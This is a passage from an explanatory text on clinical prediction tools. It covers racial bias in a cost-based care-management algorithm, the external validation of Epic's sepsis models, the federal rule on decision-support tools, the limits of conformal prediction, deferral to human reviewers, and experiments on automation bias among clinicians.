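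There were reasons to choose cost. The program exists partly to save money, and patients with high future costs may well have the most to gain. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Counting chronic conditions instead can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. None of the three outcomes measures how much the program would help a given patient, so whoever picks one has to justify it by the program's purpose and should be answerable to the patients that choice leaves out.

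Doctors' review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the actual enrollment rates, would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have produced 26.9%. The enrolled patients also weren't noticeably sicker than the random draw. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for the selection by predicted health. Practice site and insurance rules also affected who could enroll, so this is not a clean test of the doctors' judgment. But it supports Meehl's side of the argument, since a formula that predicted health would have corrected much more of the problem than the doctors did.

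The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. According to their account, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A model with the same inputs and training process that instead predicted a combined index of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build such changes into a later version.

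### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model, a form of logistic regression, recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's documentation and related reports gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

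Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, or 67%.

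That is about eight flagged patients for every true case. This might be acceptable if a nurse could check each alert in two minutes, since missing a case of sepsis is far worse than making seven unnecessary checks. But clinicians were already treating most of the 843 true cases. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the hospital had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one an alert might have helped. The absence of an alert was also very weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis, since 5.4% of hospitalizations without an alert involved sepsis, compared with about 6.6% of all hospitalizations.

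### Why the developer's figures did not carry over

A member of the Michigan team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's figures may have been correct for the question Epic asked, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care. The Michigan researchers instead combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes that had to be accompanied by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

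A definition of sepsis based on billing or treatment depends on what clinicians do, and so did one of the model's inputs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible reasons the model performed poorly elsewhere. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the hospital may later bill for sepsis. The score then counts as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

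The effect on a performance figure can be large. Let a be the share of septic patients who are already receiving antibiotics before the recorded onset of sepsis. If the model flags a fraction s₁ of these patients and s₀ of the others, then

sensitivity = a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀.

Suppose s₁ is 90% and s₀ is 30%. At a hospital where doctors usually treat before the recorded onset, a might be 70%, which gives a sensitivity of 72%. At a hospital where a is 20%, the sensitivity is 42%. The same model could produce this gap on equally ill patients because doctors' habits and the dating of onset differ. At both hospitals, the model detects only 30% of the patients who most need an alert, those whom nobody has begun to treat.

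Distribution shift can also come from differences in patients. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay, so a model can perform worse at a hospital with more of the second kind. Even a model that catches the same fraction of cases everywhere will produce more false alarms per true case where sepsis is rarer. A result from 405,000 encounters is very precise for the hospitals where they took place, but it may not hold at a hospital with different patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs for the first Epic model in external validations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

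### Who could have found the faults

The maker of the care-management algorithm knew that the algorithm predicted cost, and the maker had enough data to compare costs with illness. It made that comparison successfully after outsiders showed it what to look for. The hospital could also have found the problem, since it had the scores, patients' self-reported race and their laboratory results. It had more reason to look than the maker did, because it used predicted spending to decide who needed help.

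A primary care doctor had little chance of noticing the fault, which appeared only when someone compared Black and White patients with similar scores. For any one patient, the score was a reasonable forecast of cost and would not have looked wrong. If a doctor had 2,000 patients who resembled the hospital's as a whole, about 60 would be above the 97th percentile, and 10 or 11 of those would be Black. Even if she counted everyone's chronic conditions, chance could easily produce or hide an average difference of one condition in groups that small. The system also never prompted her to consider patients below the 55th percentile, including any it had ranked too low.

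Epic knew the sepsis model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and could have compared results across its customers. Each hospital had what it needed to test the model on its own patients, as Michigan eventually did. Hospital staff would have noticed the false alarms, but even a good sepsis score produces many. The missed cases were much harder to notice because nothing appears when the model fails to send an alert, and a doctor treating sepsis has no reason to check the patient's earlier scores to work out whether a warning should have come. Among 100 patients without an alert, she would see about five cases of sepsis, compared with about seven if the alerts had been random, and she could not detect that difference from memory.

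Clinicians can still report individual cases that look wrong, and hospitals should want them to. But it makes no sense to hold clinicians responsible for an error rate they cannot see. Whoever can count the patients the score did not flag should be responsible for monitoring that rate. This is usually the hospital for its own patients and the vendor for patterns across hospitals.

### The newer sepsis model

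The 2021 results describe a model that Epic has since revised. The second version, released in 2022, is built from decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

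This improvement shows that a developer can fix much of what an outside test finds, but performance still varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients or send far more alerts than it expected.

The headline figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case. If the aim is instead to predict sepsis within 12 hours of an alert, staff have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest amounts to about 42% of all cases.

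Clinicians' actions still affect the outcome. The study counted an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated did not count as a missed case. An alert could also prompt those orders and so help create the diagnosis that made the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Their study was not designed to test whether the model saved lives.

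They advise every hospital to validate the model locally and to plan how staff will handle false alarms. Ideally, a hospital would first record a new model's scores without showing them to anyone, so that alerts could not influence the outcomes. The four health systems could not do this with both versions because they already depended on the alerts. After the switch, a hospital can still have doctors review a random sample of records from patients without an alert, which is the most direct way to look for untreated cases. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

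### The federal nondiscrimination rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule on discrimination in health care in the Federal Register on 6 May 2024. Its section on decision support, 45 CFR 92.210 (*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*), forbids covered organizations from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. They must also make reasonable and continuing efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

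The department added the last two duties after commenters said it was hard to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features, according to the law firm Manatt in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The rule applies to hospitals, other providers and insurers. DLA Piper (2024), another law firm, reports that the department reads the rule broadly enough to include risk prediction and resource allocation, both of which describe the care-management score. A separate disclosure requirement helps hospitals find out from developers of certified health record software whether a tool relies on the listed traits.

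The section was still in the code in February 2026. On 13 July, eCFR, the government's online edition, still included the part that contains it. This does not show how often the government enforces the section.

The rule partly settles who had a duty to look, but it directs hospitals to a model's inputs. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race. A hospital following the rule would have identified the algorithm anyway, because it used age and sex, but could then have checked those two inputs without asking why the score predicted cost. The general ban might still apply to the result. The rule offers even less protection against the first sepsis model's main fault, because a score can miss two-thirds of cases in every group without discriminating.

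## Conformal prediction: a guarantee on average, not for each patient

The care-management score and the sepsis score each gave a doctor one number, without indicating how much to trust it for a particular patient. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that provide such an indication by turning a model's output into a set of possible diagnoses. The set is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, which explains much of its appeal in medicine. But the guarantee is of marginal coverage, meaning that the 90% is an average over all patients.

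### From a score to a set of diagnoses

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a set of calibration cases. These are patients whose true diagnosis the developer knows and whose records were not used to train the model. The developer gives each patient a score that is higher when the model did worse. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. For a patient who had appendicitis, the score is 0.2 if the model put the probability of appendicitis at 80%, and 0.9 if it put it at 10%.

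The developer then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of misses the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 calibration patients and a 90% target, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives appendicitis 55%, gastroenteritis 30% and a kidney stone 15%, the set is appendicitis and gastroenteritis. If the model is 90% sure of appendicitis, the set contains only that. If it spreads its probability evenly over five diagnoses, the set is empty, and somebody has to decide what to do with the patient.

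The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration patients and the new patient could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives the proof in a few lines. Leaving ties aside, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks among all 101 scores. Her set contains the true diagnosis exactly when her rank is 91 or lower, and the probability of that is 91/101, or 90.1%. In general,

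P(true diagnosis is in the set) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model produces high scores on the calibration patients, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. In an extreme case, with only eight calibration patients and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the threshold is set to infinity and the method lists every diagnosis for every patient. That list satisfies the guarantee but does not help with diagnosis.

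### The two averages

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of the common cases and 54% of the rare ones, they are right for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, or 90%. The guarantee holds, yet 46 of the 100 patients with the rare form get a set that omits their diagnosis.

What these patients would want is conditional coverage, the stronger promise that the rate holds for patients with any given characteristics x:

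P(true diagnosis is in the set | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

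The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration patients. Each calibration patient has a position between 0% and 100%, equal to the share of the population with a lower score. These positions are uniformly random, and the system's true coverage is the 91st-lowest of the 100 positions. It follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In about 95% of calibration samples, true coverage will lie between roughly 84% and 95%. A hospital that calibrates once gets one coverage level from this distribution and keeps it until it recalibrates. If that level is 84%, the sets will miss 160 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, instead of the 100 expected at 90% coverage.

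Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee effectively depends on frequent recalibration with new patients, which they consider infeasible in clinical practice. They took a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types and calibrated it many times with different samples, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the resulting systems had true coverage below 85%, and the problem disappeared only when the samples reached 200 images. In theory, the chance of falling below 85% with 10 images is nearly the same, at 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

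This objection is easier to answer than the one about rare patients, because more data solves the problem. With 1,000 calibration patients, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. A developer with fewer patients can aim higher than 90% to leave a margin. Kladny and colleagues accept that the method is valuable when the calibration set is large enough, but they object that developers advertise a guarantee for samples of any size, which may encourage hospitals to calibrate on too few patients.

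### Why no method can promise it to every patient

A better algorithm alone cannot provide conditional coverage. Vladimir Vovk proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a closely related result. As Barber and colleagues restate it, the theorem covers methods that learn from a finite number of independently drawn patients and whose guarantee must hold for every possible population, with no assumption about how outcomes relate to patients' characteristics. If such a method gives conditional coverage for a numerical outcome, such as a change in blood pressure, its intervals have infinite expected length for almost every patient. The exception is records that many patients share exactly. A model whose only inputs were sex and one yes-or-no test could be calibrated separately in each of the four groups, but with age,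 weight and a dozen laboratory values, almost every record is unique.

The proof relies on the fact that data cannot rule out a small group of patients whose records resemble a given patient's but whose outcomes are very different. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for a woman whose blood pressure should fall by about 10 points, based on similar patients. Now imagine a second population that is identical except that one person in a million has a record almost exactly like hers and a fall of 80 points. A sample of 10,000 patients has about a 99% chance of including nobody from that group, so the method will almost always receive the same data and give the same interval in both populations. For the guarantee to hold in the second population, the interval has to include 80 about 90% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so the interval usually has to include almost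 every possible value. With a fixed list of diagnoses, each diagnosis would have to be in her prediction set about 90% of the time, however unlikely it looked.

One procedure does meet the condition, by listing every possible outcome for a randomly chosen 90% of patients and none for the other 10%.

Barber and colleagues asked whether they could avoid the problem by requiring 95% coverage only in groups that make up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% marginal coverage. Such a system misses 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in a single group of the minimum size, that group's miss rate would be 5%. But prediction sets with 99.5% coverage can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The requirement is this hard to meet because it covers every group that large, including arbitrary collections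 of patients who have nothing in common.

A hospital can guarantee 90% coverage within groups it names in advance, such as men and women or several age bands, by calibrating separately within each group. Overlapping groups need more elaborate methods, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists some of them. A developer can also set a separate threshold for each true diagnosis, which statisticians call class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared this method with a single threshold on 15 datasets, a few of them medical, in which one outcome was much rarer than the other. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true answer for an average of only 30.5% of the rare cases when all outcomes shared a threshold, compared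 with 92.2% when each outcome had its own.

That is a large improvement, but the share of cases in which the set did not give a single answer rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. Each group also needs its own calibration cases. Among 1,000 calibration patients, a condition that affects 1% provides only 10 cases, so the chance of ending up below 85% coverage is again about one in five. Someone also has to choose the groups. A hospital that calibrates by age and sex has no guarantee for patients who speak little English, and it may not have recorded which patients those are.

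### Tests on medical images

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the simple version on two collections of medical images. In one, which contained photographs of seven skin conditions, overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above target for ordinary moles, which are common, and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. A dermatologist would want the reverse, because missing a melanoma is far worse than listing one unnecessary possibility for a mole.

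The other collection contained tissue images from five clinics, and the model's task was to detect tumours. Mehrtens and colleagues trained their networks on images from three clinics and found that coverage fell below its target on images from the other two. It also fell below target on images from the training clinics when they changed the proportion with tumours. Conformal prediction therefore does not protect against the kind of distribution shift that affected the first Epic sepsis model. But when the researchers recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics, coverage returned to its target. A hospital with enough labelled cases of its own can recalibrate this way without the vendor's training data.

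Even valid prediction sets may be of little use when there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two imaginary systems with 90% coverage. The first gives a correct single answer in 80% of cases, lists both answers in 10% and gives a wrong single answer in 10%. The second lists both answers in 90% of cases and gives a wrong single answer in 10%. Both systems meet the same guarantee, although the second is wrong whenever it gives a single answer.

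Coverage also says nothing about what happens to the patient. A set can contain melanoma while the software recommends a routine follow-up. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, propose tying the guarantee to that harm. Before calibration, clinicians specify the available actions, the cost of each action for each diagnosis, which diagnoses are severe and which actions would be harmful for them. The quantity to control is then

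P(harmful action | severe diagnosis).

The method penalizes harmful actions when it chooses prediction sets and actions, then tests on separate patients whether the error rate is below an agreed limit. If the evidence is strong enough, the software certifies that the error rate is below the limit. If not, it reports the observed performance without a certificate, and it makes no claims about subgroups for which it has too little evidence.

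On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, this reduced the rate of harmful actions in severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average penalty under the clinicians' table roughly tripled because the software chose cautious actions more often. With a limit of 5%, the method certified its overall claims for the chest X-rays and for a set of skin images. It also certified its claim about melanoma, but not its claim about squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, despite no errors in the 42 available cases. After correction for testing many claims, those 42 cases could rule out only error rates above 21.6%. Without the correction, they would still have ruled out only rates above about 7%. With a limit of 1%, the method certified none of the claims. Certifying the chest X-ray claim would have required at least 1,233 severe cases with no errors, and Li and Yu had 366.

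A hospital learns more from a refusal to certify a claim than from an average that hides the gap, because it can see how many more cases to collect. The safety of the result still depends on the penalties people assign to harmful actions. When Li and Yu halved these penalties for the chest X-rays, the error rate rose to about 3%. Their tests used old images and modelled actions, so they do not show whether any patient would fare better. The sets were also long, averaging more than six of the eight possible diagnoses for the skin images.

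### Whether the uncertainty is personal

Many clinicians have called for reliable measures of uncertainty for each patient, which the theorems seem to forbid. In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023), Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on accuracy over a population and neglect each patient's uniqueness. They say that part of a doctor's job is to convey uncertainty to patients sensitively, and that a tool that gives only its best guess makes this harder. They recommend conformal prediction as a source of personalised measures of uncertainty. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), by a larger, overlapping group of researchers, repeats the demand for rigorous assessments of uncertainty about individuals.

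Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, agrees with the aim but objects to the proposed solution. She writes that conformal methods can provide relaxed versions of conditional coverage, but no truly personalised measure of uncertainty. She suspects that people confuse a prediction set built from a patient's own record with a probability about that patient. One patient's set may contain one diagnosis and another's four, but the 90% is an average over patients. The same confusion appears in other papers. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, on skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal, but adds that the method provides an uncertainty bound for each individual. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction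 in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, presents conformal prediction as the way to determine how much confidence a prediction warrants for the individual patient.

Hullman also criticises sceptics who reject all conformal prediction because of the limits of its simplest version. Class-conditional and group-conditional methods exist, as do methods that keep their coverage under kinds of distribution shift that users specify in advance. Mehrtens and colleagues mention the methods for separate groups and classes, but argue that these need separate calibration data for each combination of attributes, that such data may be impossible to collect for rare diseases, and that it might do more good if developers used it to improve the model.

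Hullman seems right about the mathematics, but much of Banerji and colleagues' case still holds. A doctor who sees four diagnoses instead of one learns that the model could not separate them, and she can order another test. This may be useful even without an exact probability. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes a similar benefit for software that outlines structures on medical scans. The uncertain regions were mostly at the edges of structures and where the software had marked something that was not there, so a reviewer would know where to look. Nobody has yet validated this in clinical practice.

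Developers can also report a different kind of uncertainty, which is how much a patient's estimated risk might have changed if they had built the model from a different sample of patients. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* recommends this because many models come from datasets too small to give stable predictions for individuals. It adds that this uncertainty is difficult to explain to patients and that doctors should not always try.

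### Handing the uncertain cases to a person

If software can identify the cases it finds difficult, an obvious next step is deferral, in which the system hands those cases to a human and decides the rest. The basic result is Chow's rule. Let m be the probability of the most likely diagnosis, let a wrong answer cost 1 and let a referral cost d. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the system should refer the patient when

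1 − m > d.

If a referral is counted as a tenth as bad as an error, the system refers every patient for whom its confidence is below 90%. When some errors are worse than others, the calculation uses the two error weights that set the decision threshold instead of a single weight for all errors.

The rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct and d really is the full cost of a referral. But a doctor who receives the case can also be wrong. If c is the cost of her time and h is the probability that she errs on this kind of patient, the system should refer when

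1 − m > c + h.

Suppose the model is 85% confident and c is 0.05. Answering has an expected loss of 0.15. If the doctor is wrong about such patients 5% of the time, referral has an expected loss of 0.10 and is the better choice. If she is wrong 20% of the time, referral has an expected loss of 0.25, and the software should decide, even though the patient and the model are the same.

Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues described in 2018, takes into account the human's likely performance as well as the model's confidence. Such a system can learn from past human decisions where people tend to do better than the model, and send them those cases. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* sets out a simpler rule, which refers a patient when the model's probabilities are too spread out, without considering how well a person would do.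 The paper notes that this measure of uncertainty generally has no formal coverage guarantee.

A developer can use calibration cases to find a confidence level above which, with high probability, the model's accuracy is at least, say, 95%. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this over accepting a conformal prediction whenever the set contains a single diagnosis, a practice they found in several publications. Conformal prediction does not guarantee the accuracy of those single answers, as the imaginary system whose definite answers were all wrong shows.

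But a guarantee about the cases the software keeps leaves out the patients it passes on. If the software decides a share r of cases with accuracy a, and a doctor decides the rest with accuracy b, then

overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the software decides 900 of 1,000 cases and defers the other 100 to a doctor. If it is right about 98% of the cases it decides, that is 882 correct decisions. If the doctor is right about 90 of the deferred cases, the total is 972, but if she is right about only 60, it is 942. If the software would have been right about 70 of those 100, the total without deferral would have been 952, so deferring to a doctor who is right about 60 would have harmed patients. The benefit of deferral therefore depends on the doctor's accuracy on the difficult cases that the software selected, which a study of her performance on ordinary patients does not measure.

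Estimates of the benefit of deferral therefore depend on how accurate the human reviewer is assumed to be. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, deferral saved money or reduced harm under standard settings only if the reviewer's error rate was below 18%. The version designed to control costs sent 71.9% of cases to a human on average, leaving less than a third for the software. The size of the saving is uncertain, because the paper gives the average cost of never deferring as 0.340 in its summary table and 0.510 in its text. Li and Yu found a similar tendency to refer when they added a referral option and assumed it was harmless. At the lowest referral penalty they tried, the software referred every patient.

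Singh and colleagues treat the reviewer's error rate as fixed, but *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it is. The researchers first examined which cases three deferral methods send to people. In a collection of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the pneumothorax cases. This may be sensible, since the model most needs help with these cases, but it means that a reviewer sees a very different mix of patients from the one in the clinic.

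Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of pictures matters by asking members of the public to sort galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The 226 people in the analysis each saw 150 pictures that a deferral method had passed on, without the model's answers and without feedback. Depending on the group, 50%, 90% or 10% of the pictures showed smooth galaxies. People correctly classified about 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but only 62% when 90% of the pictures were smooth. In both unbalanced sets, people were less accurate on the more common kind of galaxy, so their overall accuracy was 65% or 66%, compared with 75% in the balanced set.

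Based on an exploratory analysis, the researchers suspect that after a long run of identical answers, people began to doubt themselves and switched to the other answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. In earlier studies of airport security and breast cancer screening, people made the opposite mistake and missed the rare cases. Radiologists may also behave differently from volunteers who have just learned to classify galaxies, so the ten-point drop should not be used to predict how accuracy would change in a hospital. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same regardless of which cases a system sends her. A hospital that introduces deferral would have to remeasure its reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases, and do so again whenever it changes the deferral rule. If doctors' accuracy dropped by a similar amount in the example above, 10 more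 of the 100 deferred patients would get a wrong diagnosis, even though the software's guarantee would still hold.

### What perfect conditional coverage would leave out

If someone found assumptions that were true and strong enough to avoid the impossibility theorems, a hospital could have software whose prediction sets contained the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with any given record. A good average could then no longer hide poor results among elderly patients, for instance, as long as the record included age. But like any calibrated risk, the 95% would still describe a group of patients with the same record.

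A doctor might receive a set of diagnoses containing pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a strained chest muscle. To choose between ordering a scan and sending the patient home, she would still need a decision threshold, which the set does not include. Sometimes the choice is easy, as in one of Li and Yu's examples, where the set contains melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma and both require an urgent specialist appointment. But even then, the software recommends the appointment because of a table, written by people, that rates how bad each action would be for each diagnosis.

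The set also would not show why the model gave each diagnosis its score. A diagnosis is included because its score fell below a threshold, and the model may have produced that score for a bad reason, such as the link between asthma and survival in the Pittsburgh records. A coverage test counts the set as a success if it contains the true diagnosis, regardless of the reason for the score.

A system with 95% coverage leaves the true diagnosis off the list for about 50 of every 1,000 patients. If one of them has a cancer that her doctor did not look for, the hospital can show her that the software performed as promised. But the guarantee does not require anyone to tell her who decided that 5% was acceptable, why nobody checked further in her case, or who will pay for her treatment.

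## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice: experiments and trials

Having a clinician check the software's advice protects patients only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, k the share of those cases in which the clinician also ends up with the right answer, and c the share of the software's errors that she corrects. Then

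accuracy with review = a × k + (1 − a) × c,

and review beats the software alone when (1 − a) × c is greater than a × (1 − k). Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 patients and the clinician corrects half of its 10 errors. She helps five patients, but if she also overrules good advice for six of the other 90, the review does more harm than good. With better software she has less room for mistakes. If the software is right about 98 patients and she corrects one of its two errors, two wrong overrides are enough to make the result worse.

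Researchers can estimate c by planting errors in the advice and counting how often clinicians accept them.

### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free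 advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the whole gap came from the other three, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably wider among physicians who read the wrong advice.

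Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without help. Neither study shows how often clinicians would miss errors in practice. Users might be suspicious of a tool that is wrong half the time but see little reason to check one that is nearly always right.

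Two experiments from 2023, before language models were common in clinics, found the same weakness. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by radiologists' experience. The last column below applies the formula above to the 40 later mammograms, where 70% of the suggestions were correct.

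| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

On these figures, two of the three groups did worse than someone who copied every suggestion, and the most experienced readers did only slightly better. The researchers chose the error rate, so the 70% does not describe a real product. But the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% is a problem for any hospital whose main safeguard is a senior doctor looking at every image.

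In the other 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians with deliberately biased models, with and without explanations. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, list it among several studies in which clinicians kept relying on AI when its advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. There is still a case for letting experts inspect a model before anyone uses it, which is how the Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule, but spotting one wrong answer from its explanation during a consultation is harder. Clinicians may still want explanations for other reasons. In interviews summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they called explanations essential to their trust in a system, especially when they disagreed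 with it.

### Teams and the better of the two

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could consult it gained little of that advantage.

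One possible explanation is that the physicians did not know how to prompt the model well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance in a later randomized trial, and that training or a better workflow may produce larger gains.

The pooled evidence is consistent with these findings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 studies behind that result and argues that the conclusion is pessimistic because researchers gave too little attention to human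 learning in the experiments. This objection is reasonable, because a radiologist who never finds out which suggestions were wrong cannot learn when to distrust them.

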